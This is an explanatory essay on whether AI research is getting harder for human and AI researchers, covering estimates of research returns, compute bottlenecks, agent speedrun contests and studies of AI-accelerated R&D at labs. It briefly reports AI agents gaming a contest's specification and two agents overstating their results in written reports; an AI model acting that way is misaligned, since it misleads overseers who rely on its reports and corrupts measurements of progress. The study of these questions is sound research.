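As with chips, the challenge is weaker for AI research when progress means reaching a given level of performance with less computation. A more efficient training method then counts as progress whether or not anyone profits from it.

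### Dividing up the decline

When economic growth is steady, research productivity falls exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises. On Ekerdt and Wu's figures, that is between 2.6% and 3.1% a year from 1960 to 2017. If average ability fell by 1.2% a year and λ is 0.75, the decline divides roughly as follows:

| Cause | Contribution per year | Share of the decline | Would it affect AI researchers? |
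|---|---|---|---|
| Ability dilution | 1.2% | 39–47% | No, if they are copies of one model |
| Duplicated work | 0.3–0.5% | 13–15% | Yes, perhaps more or less than people |
| Everything else | 1.0–1.4% | 40–46% | In part |

"Everything else" includes depletion, the burden of knowledge and the weaker growth that Fort and colleagues found after accounting for patents. If there were no duplicated work, its share of the decline would rise to between 53% and 61%. So if Ekerdt and Wu are right about ability, depletion can explain at most about 60% of the economy-wide fall since 1960. It could explain far less, or almost none if Fort and colleagues are right that ideas are no harder to find.

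There is no good estimate of how much of the remainder comes from the burden of knowledge. Benjamin Jones estimated how much great innovators lose by starting late, but people who are still studying mostly do not count as researchers, so their lost years need not lower progress per researcher. Narrower expertise would lower it, but the evidence on specialisation is not enough to tell by how much.

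The split between researchers and ideas also depends on the period. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by a little over 5% a year between 1930 and 2015, partly because research effort grew very quickly before 1960 and partly because economic growth later slowed. Even if ability had fallen by 1.2% a year throughout, dilution would explain less than a quarter of that decline. When Bloom and colleagues assumed faster wage growth, which in effect corrects for dilution of about this size, most of the decline remained.

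Human limits probably explain a substantial part of the decline across the economy since 1960, but ability dilution is the only one that anyone has measured well enough to estimate its share. These estimates do not apply to a single field such as AI research, which can recruit highly able people from physics or mathematics as it grows and so may suffer much less dilution than the economy as a whole.

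## What AI progress made by human researchers shows

People did nearly all AI research until very recently, so its history shows how quickly the work got harder for them. Most estimates of r for AI are above 1, compared with about 0.3 for the US economy. But these estimates are uncertain, and they mix the difficulty of the ideas with changes in the research workforce and an enormous increase in computing power.

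### Estimates of r for AI and other software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Two of them, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), belong to AI. The others are SAT solvers, which search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions; linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits; and the chess program Stockfish.

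They measured progress by how fast the resources needed to reach a given level of performance fell. The resource was practice for reinforcement learning and computation for the other subjects. To measure effort, they used OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, to count the different people who had published papers on each subject. For chess, they instead counted the tests that Stockfish's developers ran each day.

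| Software | Period | Growth in efficiency | Central r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.8 | about 0.6–1.1 |

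For each subject in the first four rows, Erdil and colleagues had only one observation, the average rate of progress over the whole period. They began with a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and used that observation to narrow it. The rate for SAT solvers is especially rough because it combines the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with another study's conclusion that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

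Chess has much better data, with 255 measurements of the efficiency of the program Stockfish. Estimating r for chess by dividing one growth rate by another gives 2.4, about three times the value that Erdil and colleagues found by fitting the whole equation. This shortcut is unreliable here because it works best when progress and effort both grow steadily, and Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

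Erdil and colleagues also tested whether research effort had a detectable effect on progress. They found one for chess but had too little data to run the test for the other four kinds of software. When they ran it on Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, they could not rule out that effort had no effect (λ = 0). Effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 66 years of data contained about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

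*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the same method to three areas of AI and obtained the central values of 1.2 to 1.9 mentioned earlier. Language models had the highest estimate, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21, which is entirely above 1. The 90% ranges were 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

Chan and colleagues calculate what these numbers would imply if AI took over all AI research and nothing else held it back. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and if the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Ho and Whitfill call such values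 unrealistic and put more trust in the ratio of λ to β. With the same ratio and a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

Estimates based on the inputs of AI companies are lower. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, when its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computation about 3.7-fold. They gave computation two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, as studies of language models suggest, these figures give an r of about 0.96. Using newer data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and computation for experiments all roughly triple each year, which makes r equal to 1.

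These lower numbers also leave out some effort. OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would therefore lower the growth rate of effort and raise r.

### What a count of authors measures

To predict AI researchers' progress from these estimates, one has to know whether human researchers in AI became more or less effective as the field grew, which a count of authors does not measure. Eth and Davidson warn that the average quality of researchers may have changed, and r has to be corrected for any such change, as the previous section showed.

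The correction is probably smaller for AI than for the whole economy, because AI has improved so much faster. In computer vision, efficiency doubled about 13 times in ten years, and figures from Erdil and colleagues imply that the number of authors doubled about nine times. If the average author became half as effective over that decade, a fall that took American researchers six decades by Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, effective effort would have doubled about eight times, and r would rise from about 1.45 to 1.6. In the whole economy, the same loss nearly doubled r, because the number of researchers had doubled only about twice, based on one set of Ekerdt and Wu's growth rates.

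r in computer vision would reach 2 only if the average author had become more than 80% less effective in ten years. This is more plausible if most of the new authors were not doing work that advances the field. Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do research on AI software, but that the vast majority are not trying to improve the most advanced systems. If the group trying to improve those systems grew 50-fold while the total number of authors grew about 600-fold, r would be about 2.4.

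The 600-fold growth also partly reflects how the field was defined. Erdil and colleagues counted papers that OpenAlex had labelled as both computer vision and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Deep learning was a small specialty in 2012. Someone who had worked on computer vision for 20 years would be counted only after switching to deep learning, and would then look like a new researcher. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that narrow measures of a new field grow faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. If the real effort behind computer vision doubled every two years, r would be 2.7.

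Language models raise a similar problem. Modern ones use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, a technique heavily inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language would leave that work out, but adding every paper on computer vision would include a lot of research unrelated to language models. As Chan and colleagues point out, leaving out a neighbouring field distorts r only if its workforce grew at a different rate.

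The estimate of r also depends on whether research effort is measured by counting people or papers. Ho and Whitfill describe their measure as the number of papers, but Chan and colleagues describe the same measure as the number of authors. In a count of papers, a researcher who publishes half as much counts as half as much effort, so the count already adjusts for some of the decline in effectiveness. If researchers instead split their work into more papers with less in each, effort will seem to have grown faster than it did, and the estimate of r will be too low.

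### Signs of human limits in AI research

Direct evidence on the burden of knowledge in AI is limited. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post from the effective altruism community, looks for it in papers published between 1983 and 2023. The sample contains 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, and 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations each. Using the same venues throughout was meant to keep editorial standards roughly constant. The average numbers of authors and references both rose over time, and they rose faster among the preprints.

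The author took this as good evidence that newcomers to AI have more to learn. A reader replied that universities now expect graduate students to publish more papers, which they can do by working together, and that customs about how many papers to cite may also have changed. The reader also believed, without having the figures, that the number of papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. The author conceded that the original wording was too strong, but thought the trends still provided weak evidence for the burden of knowledge, because patents show similar trends that academic customs can't explain.

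The critic's argument is more convincing. Longer reference lists may only show that there are more papers to cite. Teams may have grown because large experiments need more engineers, even if each member has no more to learn than before. Jones had stronger evidence about inventors because he found that, as well as working in larger teams, they were starting later and specialising more narrowly. The post did not measure age or specialisation. It also did not separate first-time authors from established ones, as earlier studies of mathematics and economics had done, though its author gave about an 80% chance that the trends would still appear after separating them.

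There are good reasons to expect the burden of knowledge in AI to be small. Deep learning made much of what earlier specialists knew unnecessary, such as how to write rules by hand for detecting edges in a picture. A student who began in 2015 could skip most of it, much as young physicists in the 1920s could skip parts of the older theory. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, made another body of expertise optional. The burden may have grown again since then.

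AI's fast growth did not necessarily cause severe ability dilution, because in 2012 the field had hired very few of the most able people and could draw more of them from other fields as pay and prestige rose. The average researcher might even have become more able. In that case, effective effort grew faster than the number of authors, and the true r is lower than the estimates.

Career records could settle much of this. If the burden of knowledge is growing, newcomers should make their first important contribution later, and those who work alone should change subjects less often. One could test for dilution by comparing people who entered the field in 2012, 2017 and 2022 at the same career stage, for instance by how often later AI systems adopted their methods. If dilution is severe, the later groups should do worse on average and vary more. AI companies also have useful data, and Cunningham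 and colleagues ask them to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately.

### Progress that depends on scale

Computing power grew even faster than the number of researchers. The computation used to train notable AI models rose about fourfold a year, so researchers had more and more computing power to use in their search for better algorithms. Some of the progress that economists attribute to researchers' ideas may have come from this added computing power.

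*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of hundreds of published models, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components saved less than half the computation. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to transformers, made a small model about eight times as efficient. With other researchers' estimates for better training data and several other improvements added, the total was still less than 100-fold.

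Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the neural networks that transformers largely replaced in language modelling, at different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Projecting this trend to the computation typically used for notable models in 2023, they estimate that switching to transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. Dividing computation better between larger models and more training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grew with scale. Improvements that help equally at every scale brought the total gain to 3,360-fold.

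The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which makes it harder to say how fast algorithms are improving. If researchers invented the transformer and then stopped work while developers kept building larger models, each new transformer would have a larger advantage over an LSTM of the same scale than the last one did. Algorithmic efficiency would appear to rise every year, even though nobody had had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of modern models improved by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

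Their largest transformers had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading models in 2023, so a small error in the trend would grow over such a long projection. When they varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in each direction, the scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the gain. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, since researchers have spent far less time learning how to scale up LSTMs than transformers.

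The statistical study found, by contrast, that improvements which grow with scale were negligible. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence on this point, because an experiment can change the algorithm while holding computation fixed. In the statistical study's data, computation and calendar time rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Their results could change r a great deal. A 22,000-fold gain is about 14 doublings, while a 100-fold gain is fewer than seven. If the same research produced both, r for small models is less than half of r for large ones, and an estimate of 1.9 would fall below 0.9. The next table applies several rates of progress to Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples each year:

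| Measure of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, upper limit (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Models of the scale typical of notable models at each date (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
| Initial training of language models (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All software improvements (highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite) | 10-fold | 2.1 |

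These comparisons are rough because the figures for progress and effort come from different years. The last row includes improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to reason at length before it answers. Most estimates of r leave these improvements out, which could make them too low. The estimates could also be too high because they include progress that came from larger computers rather than from researchers.

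Cunningham and colleagues offer two interpretations of the dependence on scale. One is that better algorithms are of little use without more computation. They illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. In this model, AI researchers who improved algorithms on a fixed stock of computers would soon stop increasing capability.

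The other interpretation is that researchers found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have large computers. If computing power had stopped growing, they might have looked for ways to get more out of small training runs, as some university laboratories do today. On this interpretation, the slow progress of small models partly reflects a lack of interest, and AI researchers who concentrated on the problem might do much better. The historical record can't show which interpretation is right, because computing power never stopped growing.

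### Computation for experiments

Researchers also need computation to find out whether their ideas work. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important improvement may look minor in a small experiment, so researchers may need a large one to recognise it. If computing power stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers grew rapidly, each could run fewer experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. A company that can easily replace thinking with computation should respond by buying far more computation per employee.

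Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the price of computation relative to pay leads a company to use about 2% more computation per employee. Either input can largely replace the other when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, a shortage of one eventually limits how much the other can contribute.

Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58 in their simpler model, which counts the total computation available for research. This suggests that a very large number of AI researchers could make progress without much additional computation. Their other model assumes that companies have to test ideas on AI systems nearly as large as their best ones. Progress then depends on how many of these experiments a company can run, and each experiment required more computation as the best systems grew. This model gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible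 in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that additional thinking is useless without additional experiments.

Whether r matters depends on which of these models is right. If σ is above 1, a self-improving AI workforce speeds up whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then already have been enough for an explosion.

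Their data are too weak to choose between the two. They had 27 observations, guessed some of the salaries, and could not separate researchers from other staff. They also assumed that every company always used one-third as much computation for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both results could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that this would affect the model with large experiments most.

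Ho and Whitfill take a middle course and set σ to 1. With computation given two-thirds of the weight, research effort is:

E = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3)

Here K is the computation for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI. If K stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 26%. The r that applies to a self-improving workforce is then one-third of the estimated r, so the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even the 2.1 in the last row of the table becomes 0.7.

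Suppose r is 1.5, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The second doubling takes about nine and a half months without a shortage of computation, but about 15 months with this formula and a fixed K, even though ideas are equally hard to find in both cases.

The two-thirds weight is uncertain. It rests on the assumptions that companies divide their budgets between staff and computation in the most productive way, and that the division reflects what each contributes. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that is consistent with this weight, in which salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. But the right weight for a workforce of AI researchers may differ from the weight for the people who work at AI companies today.

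Progress could also accelerate greatly before a shortage of computation stopped it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the formula that Benjamin Jones used for research tasks, but with an exponent θ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. Unlimited superhuman AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times faster on the same computers, compared with a limit of twofold in the earlier example, where θ was −1. Nobody has a good estimate of the true value of θ for AI research.

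AI researchers might also find ways to do research with less computation. If experiments a thousandth of the size of a leading model predicted its behaviour accurately, a company could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu show that a one-time improvement of this kind does not affect whether progress keeps accelerating. To affect that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient algorithms would help if they reduced the computation needed for useful experiments, but not if every experiment had to keep up with the newest models, because the same algorithms also make those models more powerful.

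The need for computation would constrain any researcher, human or AI, so it is not a specifically human limit. A shortage of computation stops researchers from trying their ideas but doesn't make good ideas rarer, so it is not depletion either. The two are easy to confuse in the historical record, because rapidly growing computing power could have hidden some of the depletion. Human researchers in AI might have slowed down considerably if they had still been using the computers of 2012.

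To help separate the two, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computation and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of research labour as well, and using AI agents in place of people, because few companies would want to reassign their staff and computers at random for months.

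## What happens when AI agents do the research

AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can now propose a change to a training program, test it and keep it if it works. If their progress slows, depletion or the agents' own limits could be the cause, but longer education and ability dilution could not. In most experiments so far, agents made quick, easy progress and then slowed down while better ideas remained, which suggests that their own limits were the cause.

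### Ideas within reach

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. Once the robot has picked every apple within reach, running it again achieves nothing, even if many apples remain higher up.

In their model, each dollar spent on people or agents finds a constant fraction of the remaining ideas that they can reach. If p is the share of ideas within the agents' reach, then:

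share of ideas left = p · e^(−h−a) + (1 − p) · e^(−h)

Here h is spending on people multiplied by the rate at which they find ideas, and a is the same product for agents. People affect both parts of the equation, but agents affect only the first.

Suppose that agents can reach 60% of the ideas and find them at ten times the human rate per dollar. With rates of 1 and 0.1 per unit of spending, the equation gives these results:

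| Units of spending | Ideas found by agents alone | Ideas found by people alone | Ideas found with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 10% | 38% |
| 3 | 57% | 26% | 57% |
| 10 | 60% | 63% | 79% |
| 20 | 60% | 86% | 92% |

The best plan is to spend the first 2.6 units of the budget on agents and the rest on people. Agents look far better than people when the budget is small and worse when it is large, so a comparison between them means little unless it states the budget. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that the agents of March 2026 could improve well-studied programs by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Running an agent twice would not give twice the improvement, because both runs would find the same ideas.

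After the agents have finished, people still find the same fraction of the remaining ideas per dollar spent on them, so the agents have produced a one-time gain. A stronger generation of agents can reach more ideas and produces another gain. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because companies release new models often and people also use AI to speed up their own work.

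When the ideas improve AI itself, each generation of agents helps extend the reach of the next. If one additional step of reach gives access to 20 new ideas, and each idea extends the next generation's reach by 0.06 steps, then one step leads to 1.2 more, and progress accelerates without human help. With only 15 new ideas per step, one step leads to 0.9 more, and the gains shrink until they stop. The outcome depends on how many ideas lie just beyond the agents' current reach, which nobody can observe in advance.

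In this model, the possible improvements are apples on a tree that never grows new ones. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human discovery may open up further improvements that agents can find. For example, a new kind of network has many settings that need tuning. Agents would then keep contributing as long as people, or stronger agents, kept making deeper discoveries.

### The NanoGPT speed contest

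A public contest documents both human and AI work on one problem unusually clearly. Contestants try to train NanoGPT, a small language model, to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on the same hardware. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 to 1.4 minutes.

Cunningham and Shetty found that AI systems were credited with helping to set four recent records. One AI contribution replaced slow loops with faster library calls, which cut the time by about 1.2%. Another combined two operations to avoid writing intermediate results to memory, which cut it by about 0.9%. By contrast, a human contestant cut the time by 21% in October 2024 by inventing Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Developers have since used Muon to train some very large models.

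This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since Muon came when training still took half an hour and there was more time to save. But people kept finding deeper ideas. In January 2026, one contestant introduced a new form of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words in a text to each other.

Two of the most prolific human contestants estimated that each further 1% cut in training time took them about 14 hours of work. They said this stayed roughly constant as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, because improvements in their intuition and tools roughly offset the growing scarcity of ideas. If they are right, the measured β was near zero over this short range even though ideas were getting scarcer. Agents that spent up to $10,000 each on a record from March 2026 improved it by about 1 to 1.5%, no more than these contestants would expect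 to achieve in about 20 hours.

Agents have also found improvements that experts missed. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on nanochat, his own program for training small language models. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together reduced training time by about 11%. Karpathy had not found them by hand, although he said the work was not yet novel or ground-breaking. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by trial and selection, sped up an important part of the training software for Google's Gemini models by 23%.

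Most of these gains came from trying many small changes, which agents can do cheaply. The gains show that people had left useful ideas untried, probably because each offered too little to justify an expert's time. This is a modest human limit, and removing it gives a one-time gain unless new small improvements keep appearing.

### What a stronger model's gains prove

Agents from 2026 differ greatly in how much progress they make. Prime Intellect, an AI company, held a NanoGPT contest in which agents tried to reduce the number of training steps from 3,290 towards the human record of 2,600. Agents had struggled to find new ideas in the company's earlier experiments, perhaps because they relied too much on existing contributions, so this time it gave them no internet access. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, did far better than the rest. They chose better experiments, ran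 them more carefully and interpreted noisy results more sensibly. But no agent produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful techniques resembled published ones.

*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest, to train an image classifier quickly, in which Fable went further. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly made minor adjustments, and every run of both models shortened the training schedule in much the same way. Fable introduced innovations to a program that neither earlier model had been able to build on. As the title says, Fable also gamed the specification, exploiting the contest's rules in unintended ways, so some apparent gains in such contests may not be real progress.

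If one agent stalls and a stronger one then improves the same program, the first must have stalled because of its own limits, since there were still ideas to find. An economist who watched only the first agent would see its research productivity fall to almost nothing and might wrongly conclude that the field had run out of ideas.

But the stronger agent's success does not show that ideas have stopped getting harder to find. Suppose each further 5% improvement requires an agent that costs ten times as much to develop as the last. Agents could keep finding improvements, but each one would cost far more than the one before. To show that ideas were no longer getting harder to find, a study would need to find that successive gains of equal size did not require more and more resources, including those spent on developing better agents.

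Even if the strongest available agent stalled, that would not prove depletion, because a stronger one might continue. Depletion is easier to establish where mathematicians have proved a limit, or where many different kinds of searcher stall at the same point. The agents in these contests share much of their training material and behave in many of the same ways, so a stall they have in common is weaker evidence than one shared by as many different kinds of searcher.

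### More ideas and more searchers

Researchers can have an existing agent search more widely instead of waiting for a stronger one. In the Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) claims that AI can search more possible learning algorithms than human researchers could by hand. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the automated system behind such a search. A language model proposes ideas in ordinary words, and the system turns hundreds of them into code and runs the experiments in parallel. The results guide the next round of proposals.

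The experimenters tried this on pre-training, in which a language model first learns from a large body of text, and post-training, which teaches it particular skills. They used an evolutionary search, which keeps the most successful ideas and generates variations on them. Within ten rounds, it cut the training time of a basic NanoGPT program from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 and raised the accuracy of a post-trained model from 48.0% to 69.4%. However, gains from most of the language models levelled off early, and more search only occasionally kept producing better results.

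A search can level off for reasons other than the searcher's limits. In Kortum's model of random draws, improvements become rarer whoever is searching. But human contestants had already cut NanoGPT's training time to a few minutes, so many good ideas clearly remained when this search slowed down, although the two set-ups were not identical.

The experimenters also used reinforcement learning to train the language model to propose ideas that score well. Its average idea got better, but its best ideas did not, because it increasingly proposed the same simple changes. Discoveries depend on the best ideas, so this kind of training can make an AI researcher more reliable without making it more inventive.

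Adding more agents also has limits. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same areas published in 2026. Groups of agents matched far less of the human work than human research communities did. As the groups grew up to 17 times larger, their matches levelled off well below the human level. The agents often chose the same problems as people but much less often arrived at the same concrete methods. Giving them more background about the field made their proposals more varied but not much closer to the human work.

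This suggests a low λ for copies of an agent, because extra copies soon add nothing new. But *IdeaTaste* uses human choices as the standard, so a brilliant proposal that no person pursued would count as a failure. The result is stronger evidence that agents search differently from people and repeat themselves than that their ideas are worse.

### Getting more from each experiment

Agents can also get by with fewer experiments by choosing them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and defending models against hostile prompts. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

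The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They used the same coding system and had the same limits. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computation the model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much computation, which made it 2.3 times as efficient. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of the expert's pay.

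Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This matters for the view that a shortage of computation will hold AI researchers back. Whitfill and Wu showed that a one-time saving on experiments would not change whether progress keeps accelerating, but savings that keep growing might. *TasteVal* provides some of the first direct evidence that savings are growing, although this evidence comes from small experiments on a single chip.

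More thinking could also partly replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53% more. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. In a separate test, they asked models to predict experiments' scores from descriptions. Recent models had closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of a simple guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Better predictions let a researcher skip experiments that are likely to fail, and a lower β would require those predictions to improve steadily.

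The models' final scores improved much more slowly. Measured relative to the experts' scores, they doubled about every 15 months throughout the period, with no sign of acceleration. This may be because further gains take much more computation near expert level. If doubling the computation raises a score by only 15%, then doubling the score every 15 months is equivalent to doubling the computation every three months. In that case, the rapid rise in efficiency would reflect steeply diminishing returns within each task.

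However, later models kept finding improvements for longer. Only 21% of runs with GPT-5, released in 2025, improved their chosen solution after the first 30 hours of chip time, compared with 43% of runs with the newer Claude Fable 5.1. This fits the apple-picking model, in which better agents reach more ideas before they stall.

The tasks rewarded skilful use of known methods more than invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final solutions by novelty. None contained a major component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts invented nothing by this standard either. Of their solutions, 20% tuned an existing method, 72% combined existing ones and 8% changed a component. The lack of inventions may therefore be due more to the 40-hour tasks than to the limits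 of AI.

These tasks also gave quick and clear feedback, which real research often lacks. In four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the test without telling the models how their solutions would be scored. Efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the fall was not statistically significant. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

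### Inventing a method

The research group Epoch AI set a harder test, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one people had recently discovered (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the paper that introduced it. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computation, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both agents overstated their results in their written reports.

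This stall can't be due to depletion, because people had already found a better idea. Two newer models that had already learned about the method did better but still did not fully match it, so part of the difficulty was making the idea work.

Epoch AI's test sets a higher standard for the agents than *TasteVal* does, because it compares them with a successful paper. Many human researchers probably worked on similar problems and found nothing as good, and a typical expert with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the improvement. The test also covers only one method. It shows that agents could not reliably produce a successful invention, but not how much worse they are than an average researcher.

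*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives two more cases in which success was hard to check automatically. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. *TasteVal* and these tests are compatible if agents have become very good at choosing the next experiment within a well-defined problem but remain much weaker at defining the problem or finding an unfamiliar approach. A field might then seem to get harder for AI researchers because it requires a kind of thinking they can't yet do well.

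### The pace inside AI companies

Research at AI companies combines people, agents and rapidly growing computing power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied such research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

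Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less closely adapted to such tests than other companies' are.

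METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. It guessed AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI agents also tend to do best. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its 80% estimate.

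A smaller pilot measured the effect of a better model more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours trying to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone worked on the same problem, so the difference can't come from some people having harder ideas to find. The pilot measured how effectively people searched with each model, but it didn't test whether the next improvement would be harder to find.

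### Is the improvement strong enough to sustain itself?

Faster progress could come from a growing workforce and more computers as well as from AI. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to find out whether AI's contribution alone could keep progress accelerating, so they asked how much more productive research becomes when the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by one point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point above Opus 4.7.

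Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three parts:

r × (gain in research effort per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set r to 1, as described in the previous section. From past models, they estimated that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard, so a 4.5-point rise must double research effort. This means research effort must grow by about 15% per point.

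The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, while early coding agents in February 2025 had no clear benefit. The index rose 16 points between those dates, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 47%, so progress would slow if human labor and computing power stopped growing.

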